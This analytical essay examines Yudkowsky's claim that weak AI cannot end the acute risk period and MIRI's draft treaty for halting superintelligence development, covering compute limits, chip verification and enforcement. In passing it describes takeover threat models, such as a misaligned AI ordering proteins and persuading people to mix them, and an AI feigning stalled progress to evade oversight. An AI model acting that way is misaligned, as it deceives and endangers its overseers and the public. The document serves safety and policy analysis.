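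A commenter on Yudkowsky's list argued that a system that can disrupt the plans of every other AI company can probably also disrupt the plans of the company that built it. The argument is persuasive if the system has to overcome the other companies' defences, but not if governments order those companies to stop.

Yudkowsky did not claim to have proved that powerful AI must be dangerous. He asked whether an AI could be good at designing nanosystems without also being superhuman at manipulating people, and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He said people might safely design nanosystems with a successor to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding system, if the problem were no different in kind from predicting how proteins fold. He didn't believe this, but he called a narrow nanoengineer one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance.

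The premise about trial and error makes such a miracle less likely. A Go program can lose a million games with almost no consequences, but nobody can make a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology. Nor can anyone make a thousand failed attempts to burn the world's GPUs, because people would notice. A system would have to learn on safe, easily repeated tasks and then succeed at a very different one while remaining aligned.

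In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested getting around the shortage of practice by training another narrow system to generate the missing examples. Yudkowsky objected that too few examples to train the first system would also be too few to train the generator. His objection holds if both systems must learn from the same expensive experiments, but it is less clearly right if the generator can use known physics or data from elsewhere.

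Yudkowsky could not entirely rule out an AI scientist that has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he thought people were very unlikely to find one before they found a system that thinks deeply. The language model he and Ngo were arguing about was GPT-3, released in 2020, so he was forecasting what later systems would be able to do.

### The two thresholds

Let *U* be the lowest capability at which AI can end the acute risk period, and *D* the lowest capability at which a misaligned system is catastrophic. A system of capability *c* can end the period if *c* is at least *U*, and it is passively safe if *c* is below *D*. To do both, it must satisfy

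U ≤ c < D.

A weak pivotal act therefore exists only if *U* is below *D*. Yudkowsky's claim is that *U* is at least as high as *D*.

Both thresholds involve a choice. A misaligned system does not change from harmless to catastrophic at one exact point, so *D* depends on how large a chance of catastrophe people will accept. Someone who tolerates a 10% chance will put *D* higher than someone who tolerates only 1%. Likewise, *U* depends on how reliably the act has to work.

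The single scale also leaves out a point Ngo cared about, that a system can be good at one thing and bad at another. Suppose instead that each system has a profile that gives its level at every skill. Let *P* be the set of profiles that can end the period, and *K* the set that are catastrophic if misaligned. A weak pivotal act then needs a profile that is in *P* but not in *K*. A system that is brilliant at engineering but knows nothing about people might have such a profile. If all abilities rise together, as the comparison with red and blue cars suggests, the available profiles lie along a line and the condition reduces to *U* < *D* again.

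### Why smooth progress does not settle the order

*Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, criticises arguments that divide AI into weak systems, which won't kill anyone but won't help solve alignment either, and strong systems, which could help but will kill everyone by default. If capability rises smoothly, there will be systems in between. One might be slightly superhuman in a useful field but still bad at planning to kill everyone. Developers could test alignment methods on such systems and watch for early, clumsy attempts at deception. If the warning signs increased, they could slow down or stop.

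Kulveit had raised the same objection more briefly in the discussion of Yudkowsky's list. A defender of the list replied that smooth progress is not enough, because useful capabilities must also come before dangerous ones. If the dangerous capabilities come first, smooth progress may even make things worse.

If capability rises by *g* points a year, the time between the two thresholds is |U − D| / g years. If they are 10 points apart and capability rises by 5 points a year, the gap lasts two years. If *U* comes first, people have two years in which a passively safe system can end the period. If *D* comes first, then for two years someone can build a catastrophic system but nobody can build one that ends the period. At 40 points a year, either gap lasts three months. Slow, smooth progress therefore lengthens whichever of these gaps occurs.

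A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* also described Yudkowsky's position as being that, even if progress is slow, AI becomes able to kill everyone before people can use it for a pivotal act. Kulveit responded by questioning the idea of pivotal acts. No single AI system could kill everyone at the time, and he would rather keep the world on a path where that remains true. In terms of the thresholds, he wants to keep raising *D* so that it stays ahead of the most capable system.

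They also disagreed about how much a smooth transition helps if it is fast. The commenter imagined a new algorithm that takes a system from preschooler level to superintelligence in 24 hours, which would still be continuous. Kulveit thought developers with good oversight could stop at about human level, perhaps because a small AI disaster had already taught them to be careful. The commenter expected the real transition to take a year or two, but thought this was too little time to solve hard safety problems and that competition would rule out a pause. Another reader warned that a misaligned system might pretend to have stopped improving around human level. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that he expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that destroys the world if someone runs it with more compute.

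In-between systems are therefore most valuable to developers who have time to stop and study them. A developer with a careless rival close behind may not have that time.

### What people could do without AI

Yudkowsky's denial covers only acts that a passively safe system could carry out, that would keep every later AGI from causing a catastrophe, and that people cannot already perform. The last condition, "and yet also we can't just go do that right now", excludes acts that need no AI. If people can end the period by themselves, *U* is zero and therefore below *D*, but this does not contradict Yudkowsky. He denies only that *U* lies strictly between zero and *D*, so the argument is about what weak AI adds to what people can already do.

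One of Yudkowsky's readers defended the claim that weak AI systems cannot end the period by arguing that a system weak enough to be safe cannot do anything that a committed group of humans couldn't do without it. But AI can add quantity as well as skill. Suppose that checking a billion lines of software for flaws takes ten million hours of skilled work. That would occupy 5,000 people for a year of 2,000 working hours each. A hundred thousand copies of a system no better or faster than those people would finish in 100 hours. Yudkowsky himself told Ngo that once AI can do something at all, we should expect it soon to do more of it than the whole human species. A great deal of competent work may still not end the period, but a task that nobody can do today does not necessarily require superhuman skill.

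Yudkowsky argues that people can't end the acute risk period now because other actors don't want to stop developing advanced AI and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. If every government with a dangerous project in its territory agreed to close it, and each could check that the others had done so, nobody would need an AI to overpower them.

The argument rules out ending the period through coordinated restraint only by assuming that restraint merely postpones the danger. Without that premise, it shows at most that a developer or state acting *against* the others needs a dangerous system. The premise is partly technical, since chips and algorithms do spread, but it is also a political forecast that the world will not stop progress in both.

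Ngo proposed easing the politics by using AI to monitor all potential AGI projects, well enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was racing in secret. Yudkowsky answered that real countries do not behave like this, and that any monitoring they would accept would be too weak once the know-how had spread. He also said that the AI would contribute little, so people could do this now if it were possible. That last reply is the least convincing. If countries refuse to cooperate because they cannot check on each other, better monitoring may be what they lack.

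Yudkowsky and Ngo returned to the politics in the later conversation, with help from the researcher Carl Shulman. Yudkowsky pointed out that treaties to control biological weapons had failed. Shulman explained that the major powers had not cared much about these weapons and had included no provisions for verification, while agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons included verification that worked. Ngo imagined someone with Yudkowsky's outlook in the 1930s predicting that people would be able to build nuclear bombs in their back yards 30 years after the first one. Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but noted that nobody has an incentive to start a nuclear war. Ngo also expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because it is so much more useful.

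### How cooperation and safeguards move the thresholds

*U* depends on how much resistance there is. If no government cooperates, an AI system has to defeat or evade every capable state, which may well take superhuman ability. If all the major powers cooperate and one small state holds out, ordinary pressure may be enough to stop it, perhaps with help from AI that searches for hidden projects. If every state cooperates, *U* may fall to zero. *U* rises again as chips and algorithms spread, because there are more projects to find.

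*D* depends on how well people can contain a misaligned system. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins. If laboratories refused suspicious orders, the AI would need to be more capable to do the same harm. *D* falls if companies give AI systems control of more money and machinery, because a less capable system can then cause a catastrophe.

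Developers can also restrict the system itself. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed limiting how much past information it can use, so that it cannot pursue long plans. Yudkowsky considered this a sensible but insufficient precaution. He recalled that researchers had trained the language model Transformer-XL to look back over roughly 380 tokens, or pieces of text, and found that it could use about 4,000.

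Restrictions often make a system less useful as well as less dangerous. Yudkowsky made the point by saying that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Suppose safeguards raise *D* by *d* but also raise *U* by *u*, because people now need a more capable system to do the same work, while cooperation lowers *U* by *k*. If the thresholds start at *U*₀ and *D*₀, a weak pivotal act becomes possible when

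d + k − u > U₀ − D₀.

Nobody knows any of these quantities. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the starting order, it could change. The only reason he gives why cooperation and safeguards together could not reverse it is that he expects there to be too little of both.

### Three proposed weak acts

Persuading the public is the easiest of these acts to carry out safely. Yudkowsky's example of an inadequate act is releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to provide scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thought this would be "cool" but would not stop the most careless developer. Ngo proposed a stronger form of persuasion, using arguments, demonstrations or proofs compelling enough to frighten key decision-makers into holding back AI progress. Yudkowsky equated this with superhuman manipulation, which he called just about the worst domain to try to align.

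He is right about a system that can talk anyone into anything. But a weak system might help produce a demonstration that independent experts can repeat, and such a demonstration does not depend on the presenter's skill. Persuasion alone is still not a pivotal act, because governments would have to agree on a policy and enforce it to end the period, but it can lower *U* by making them more willing to cooperate.

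Hardening the world's computers would also be fairly safe, because people could check a weak system's proposed repairs before installing them. This would make it harder for a rogue AI to spread and for thieves to steal a company's models. But it would not stop a developer from training a dangerous system on its own machines, and a superhuman system might not need to hack anything.

The same commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* listed seven threats that people would need defences against before an out-of-control AI could strike: hostile nanobots, deception that leads to nuclear war, plagues, attacks on the power grid, ecological collapse, the takeover of military hardware and information warfare. The commenter thought humanity would probably survive the failure of any one defence except the one against nanobots. If each defence independently has a 90% chance of being ready in time, the chance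 that all seven are ready is about 48%. Allowing one of the other six to fail raises the chance of an adequate defence to about 80%.

Those figures are only illustrative, and the defences would not be independent, because the same problems could delay them all. Some defences may be harder to build than the corresponding attacks, and governments would have to pay for them before the threat was certain. Defenders also have to obey laws that a rogue AI can ignore, and they may not fully trust their own AI. A military, for instance, is unlikely to give an AI system full access to the computers that control its nuclear weapons, even to make those computers more secure. Hardening can raise *D*, perhaps by a lot, but someone would have to keep improving the defences as AI became more capable.

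Machines that destroy only dangerous AI would stop other developers directly. A forum user asked why nanobots that eat "evil AGIs" would not count as a weak pivotal act, since other laboratories might welcome them and could then build any other kind of AI without worrying. "Weak" describes the AI system, though the user had taken it to mean politically mild. This milder act takes a stronger system than burning all GPUs, because the nanobots must also tell dangerous AI from harmless AI. One reply warned that copying errors could produce nanobots that eat other things.

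A reader of the 2021 dialogue asked why nanobots should be much harder to align than self-driving cars, since they could follow simple rules and people could control them remotely. Another reader explained that people would have to align the AI that builds the nanobots, not the nanobots. The first reader then suggested telling that AI little beyond physics and chemistry and testing its designs in simulations and isolated environments. This is an attempt to find a profile in *P* but not in *K*. It would work only if a system could become a superhuman engineer without learning much about people, and if the tests could show how self-replicating machines would behave after spreading across the world.

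## An international halt and how it would be enforced

The argument against weak AI systems does not rule out governments stopping AI development themselves. In 2017 MIRI expected a technology built with AI to end the acute risk period, but it now campaigns for a government halt. By 2024 it wanted the major powers to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands.

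MIRI explained in a strategy update that, until recently, it had much more hope in alignment research than in a halt, which seemed obviously hard to agree on and enforce. But the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", as Soares wrote in December 2020, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, which suggested that little time was left. Meanwhile, the public and politicians were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Senator Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

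MIRI called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and pursued them because every other plan it knew of looked worse. MIRI researcher Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better at research than at policy, and that over the next one to three years it would achieve more by influencing AI companies than by hoping for regulation.

In its communications strategy of the same year, MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. Its smaller request was for an "off-switch" that governments and companies could use later. Both depend on knowing how to enforce a halt. MIRI's Technical Governance Team tried to work this out by drafting a treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team calls the treaty's numbers best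 guesses and concedes that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

### The parties

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years.

The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

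A small Council can adjust the rules more quickly, but most countries would live under rules they could not amend, since other parties may only recommend changes.

### Limits on training and on chips

Under the draft, nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Developers have already published many of these for download, so governments cannot recall them, but governments can try to limit how much people improve them.

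The upper limit is low. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low number partly to allow for algorithms that achieve more with the same compute.

To get approval, a developer gives the Technical Body the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then agree in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body can make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

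The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. With realistic but optimistic settings, one H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a training run of *C* FLOP on *n* chips takes

t = C / (n × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

The table applies this to clusters of different sizes and adds the date by which the authors hope to have each size under monitoring.

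| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None |

Owners would have to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. Chips would count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, have fast connections between machines or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed the limit by accident. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Smaller clusters might have to move to a shared facility, where their owners would use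 them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The limit of 16 chips works well for new models, since a forbidden training run would take two years. It works less well for existing models, which might already be very capable. At the same speed, 16 undeclared chips would reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training in about 73 days.

The treaty's deadlines also appear to conflict. The main text gives governments 120 days to find, register and consolidate all clusters above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. The two would be consistent if 120 days is the deadline for owners to report their chips, and two years is the time the authorities need to find the owners who didn't.

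### How inspectors would check the chips

Verification would start at the factory, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to print them. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips also need. Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to a declared data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's emerging chip industry complicates this monitoring, but Scher and colleagues still consider it quite feasible.

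Existing chips are harder to find. By one estimate, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. Governments would require owners to report their clusters and would check the reports against the sales records of chipmakers, server manufacturers and distributors. They could also buy up chips or offer owners cheap electricity in a monitored facility.

Inspectors can find the largest sites by their power use. An H100 draws 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling. A site like that has substations and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which draw enough power to hide a data centre. These methods become unreliable below 10,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult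 to find by any method.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. The draft restricts training but allows inference, which means running an existing model. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. They could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still could not tell what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Chips might eventually be able to report their own use securely, but this would take an estimated two to five years to develop, so inspectors would need to be on site at first.

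Military and intelligence facilities would have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors than other sites. Governments would probably insist on this exception, but it is awkward because a military base is a good place to hide an AI project.

The United States and China would continue to spy on each other and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of verification. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned to both countries. Anyone who reported a violation would get protection from retaliation and, if necessary, asylum abroad with their family. Employers could not enforce contracts that required silence.

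The value of whistleblowers depends heavily on how many people know about a secret project. If each of them independently has a 2% chance per year of reporting it, a project with 200 people has a 98% chance of exposure within a year, while a project with ten has an 18% chance. The 2% is illustrative, and a government that chose its staff well would face a lower figure.

### Non-members and the use of force

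Members of the agreement would not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside it. They could also refuse to rent those countries computing power or sell them access to AI models. These restrictions are partly an incentive to join, since members could keep using their chips under supervision.

A state would also lose a lot by leaving. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its larger clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as giving the US and China kill switches in each other's data centres, but leave them out of the draft.

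A dispute between members would begin with a formal complaint. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to give an explanation. If the complaint remained unresolved, the Executive Council could help settle it. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

The last resort is a "Protective Action", which may involve sabotage through cyberattacks, the seizure of chips or a military strike on a data centre. Except in an emergency, states must first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state carrying it out must explain publicly what it is attacking and what conditions would lead it to stop. The state may not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other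 members agree in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression.

The authors spell this out because they think deterrence works better if everyone knows the consequences. The precedents they cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states are willing to use force against a dangerous programme in a weaker country, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen between two major powers.

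### A staged start

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all of this at once, so they describe one possible path in six stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. They would then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs.

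In the third stage, they would negotiate the limits and test ways to monitor each other's chips. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and, eventually, building it.

Arms control has often developed through such steps, and early ones would be useful even if the later ones failed. But none of the first three stages stops anyone from building a dangerous system. The paper itself warns that delay lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities, so a slow start could make the inspectors' job much harder.

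### Why ideas are harder to police than chips

A limit on compute is not enough while algorithms keep getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal, but nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

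*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help states trust each other to obey such restrictions. Eight target secret projects and include espionage, search warrants, interviews with researchers and sting operations. Another 12 apply to organisations that clearly have the skills to do restricted research, such as today's AI companies. For example, an AI system could check all their code for forbidden work, and auditors could work in their offices full time, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Five are meant to verify what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous knowledge and models from spreading.

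Limits on algorithmic research would be hard to enforce because a researcher can test many ideas with very little equipment. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in a day and a half, and anyone may keep twice that number of chips undeclared. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. Ideas are also harder to control than chips, because chips come from a few factories and ideas can spread through conversation.

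A small cluster is often not enough to develop new methods, because many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations bring much of their benefit only at scale. A secret group would eventually want a large cluster, and large clusters would be monitored under a working agreement. If the group tried to use one, inspectors could compare its training code with known methods and ask where any new ones came from. But this would not catch a state that also had a large secret data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

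Frontier AI development also depends on a fairly small number of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. The threat of prison would presumably deter most of them. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative.

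Enforcing a halt becomes harder if AI systems do the research. A secret project would then need chips but few people, so there would be few potential whistleblowers and hardly anyone to interview. When they wrote the treaty in 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could substantially advance AI research by themselves. A year later, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

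In that case, inspectors could no longer rely on distinguishing training from inference, because inference could itself be forbidden research. They would have to examine what models were working on, and users might disguise that work. They could instead allow only approved models, but nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a given ability. The one advantage is that people have fewer moral and legal objections to intensive monitoring of an AI system than of a human researcher.

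### A hidden cluster of 20 chips

Suppose a medium-sized member state keeps 20 H100s off its register. The chips would cost about $625,000 at 2025 prices and fit into three servers. They could perform 10²² FLOP in under six days, but would need about 1.6 years for 10²⁴. A legal cluster of 16 would take only a quarter longer, so the four extra chips gain the state very little. The state might want the chips for testing new algorithms, or the site might be one of many. Fifty such sites could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 12 days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, which is why the draft restricts research on training across separate sites.

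The chips draw about 14 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, which is too little for satellites or electricity records to reveal them. A seller's records might reveal them if they showed a delivery that was missing from the register. If the state bought smuggled chips, investigators would need an informant among the smugglers or someone else involved to talk. With ten people who knew about the cluster and the 2% chance used above, it would have a 55% chance of remaining hidden from whistleblowers for three years.

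Suppose a technician does talk to a foreign embassy. The foreign government would do better to request a "challenge inspection", a short-notice search of a suspected site, than to file a complaint. A complaint would give the accused state up to five days to answer, enough time to move three servers in a van. If the Executive Council agrees to the inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the building and search anyone who leaves. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country, enough to follow up good tips but not to search at random.

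If the inspectors find the chips, the Council can have them removed and demand closer monitoring. The inspectors would also want to know what the chips had been used for, because unauthorised development beyond the training limits counts under the draft as an attempt to build superintelligence. If the state refuses to let them in, it can expect sanctions and perhaps sabotage. Bombing a building over 20 chips would be disproportionate without good evidence of a larger programme. The main deterrent to such a small violation is therefore that its discovery would lead to a search for other sites.

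The procedure works much less well if the accused state is the United States or China, the two states most able to build superintelligence in secret. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, since the Council decides by consensus. The draft agreement is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention, as Scher notes, a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although nobody has yet requested one. After a veto, the accuser would have to rely on its own intelligence. It could take Protective Action without asking the Council first, but attacking a nuclear-armed power could start another catastrophe.

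### Surveillance and oppression

A government that can track computers, question researchers and search buildings to prevent superintelligence can use the same powers against its opponents. The powers might also become permanent, because the draft agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could help an authoritarian government.

Bostrom's idea of preventive policing is the extreme case. He imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, and software examining the recordings for signs of danger. Such a system might prevent a catastrophe, but whoever controlled it could also use it to suppress any opposition.

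Chip monitoring is far narrower because it applies only to people and companies with more than about half a million dollars' worth of specialised hardware, and inspectors need to know what the machines are doing, not what their owners say or believe. Scher and colleagues add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and control exports of sensitive technology. They suggest limiting the new powers by law, sharing control between countries and making the system's work as public as possible.

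They also argue that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control the winning system. This reply assumes that the winners could control it. But the authors think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, so by their own account the more likely alternative to a halt is a system that nobody controls. Someone more optimistic about alignment should worry more about concentrated power, but also has less reason to want a halt.

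The claim that monitoring would be narrow is harder to defend once governments police research. The number of people affected could still be small, since even 50,000 researchers would be fewer than one person in 100,000 worldwide. But some of Scher's measures would be very intrusive for those researchers. They might have to work in secured rooms without their phones, on computers that record what they do. Intelligence agencies might question people close to them, and undercover agents might offer them illegal work to see whether they accept.

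The boundary is also much vaguer, because deciding whether a piece of mathematics would bring superintelligence closer takes more judgment than checking a 16-chip limit. If researchers found a promising approach that did not need special chips, the restrictions could spread to fields such as brain-inspired computing. To show that governments can restrict research, Scher and colleagues note that the United States treated cryptography as a weapon under its export rules until 1996, and that its agencies have imposed secrecy orders on hundreds of patents related to cryptography. These examples show equally well that such restrictions can reach technology with ordinary civilian uses.

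Research limits are partly a way to avoid wider surveillance. If algorithms kept improving, governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers to maintain the halt, which the authors say is certainly not morally desirable. Monitoring a few thousand specialists could spare everyone else from surveillance if it stopped algorithmic progress. If the research leaked anyway, governments would have a reason to monitor both the specialists and consumer computers.

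Scher warns that bad actors could use some of his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He sees little risk of this in protecting whistleblowers. He also thinks automated code reviews could protect privacy by default, with a person looking only at what the software flags. A government worried about abuse could use these two measures and checks on large training runs, but not the lie detectors and sting operations. A few people working in private with eight chips would then probably go unnoticed, though they might well go unnoticed even if the government used lie detectors and sting operations.

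## How long a halt could hold

A compute limit stays fixed until governments change it, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to build a dangerous system, and cheaper chips let more people afford that compute. If this continues, a training run that only a superpower could have hidden at the start of a halt will eventually fit in an ordinary office building.

### How fast a limit loses force

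Let the margin *M* be the compute that a dangerous system would take today, divided by the compute of the largest training run that someone could get away with during the halt. If the compute needed falls *r*-fold each year, the margin runs out after

t = ln M / ln r years.

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and inspectors can prevent any run above 10²⁴. The margin is then a factor of 100. The table shows how many years this margin and two others would last.

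| Yearly fall in compute needed (*r*) | Margin of 10 | Margin of 100 | Margin of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The real margin is unknown because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. But the time a halt could hold grows with the logarithm of the margin, so at *r* = 6 a tenfold error changes the estimate by only 1.3 years, and the speed of progress matters much more.

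Cheaper chips let more people afford a run of a given size, though a system still needs the same number of operations. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the cost of a given capability falls 3.9-fold a year, and a hundredfold fall takes 3.4 years instead of the 4.2 it would take from better algorithms alone. A halt that also stopped work on better AI chips would remove most of this difference.

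### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Newer studies give higher figures.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into one capability scale. They related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F* by

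C = k ln F + b,

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* rises as algorithms and data improve. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same family share a training recipe. This gave *k* = 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

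The result depends heavily on *k*, which was estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold fall each year and the Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold fall, and the full range is 1 to 50. If extra compute helps less, better algorithms and data must explain more of the progress.

Scher took a more direct approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he tracked the least compute anyone had yet used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Leaving out one level with an implausible 30,000-fold fall lowers the average to about 25-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

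A commenter called the method unreliable because its results varied so widely, but still expected the training compute needed to match one capable model to fall about 13-fold over the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. With a 100-fold margin between the compute allowed and the compute needed, a halt could hold for 1.2 to 6.6 years across that range.

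### Why the estimates differ

The studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that others have already reached. They can use an existing model to generate training data, or train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, because the compute figure for such a model leaves out the compute used to train the model it imitates.

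If governments halt development before anyone has built a dangerous system, the lower estimates are probably the better guide, because a secret project would have no such system to imitate. The higher estimates become relevant if a company has already built one and a copy leaks, though a thief with a copy may not need to train anything. The possibility of such a leak is a good reason to halt early.

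Scher's figures also include gains from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold fall in the compute needed over a year. But the newer model writes so much more text for each answer that it costs more to run. Some newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for the tests.

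Another possibility is that much of the measured progress comes from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

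If this result is right, a halt would slow algorithmic progress simply by stopping the growth of training runs, and small secret projects would miss the largest gains. But it rests on an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude, and improvements in data were not tested. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is more easily explained by better data. Relying on a compute limit to stop algorithmic progress would therefore be unwise.

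### What limits on research would have to achieve

For a halt to last *T* years with a margin of *M*, the compute needed can fall by at most a factor of M^(1/T) a year. For a 30-year halt with a margin of 100, that factor is about 1.17. If the compute needed now falls by a factor of *r* a year, research limits would have to cut the rate of progress, measured as ln *r*, by 86% if *r* is 3, 91% if it is 6, and 95% if it is 20.

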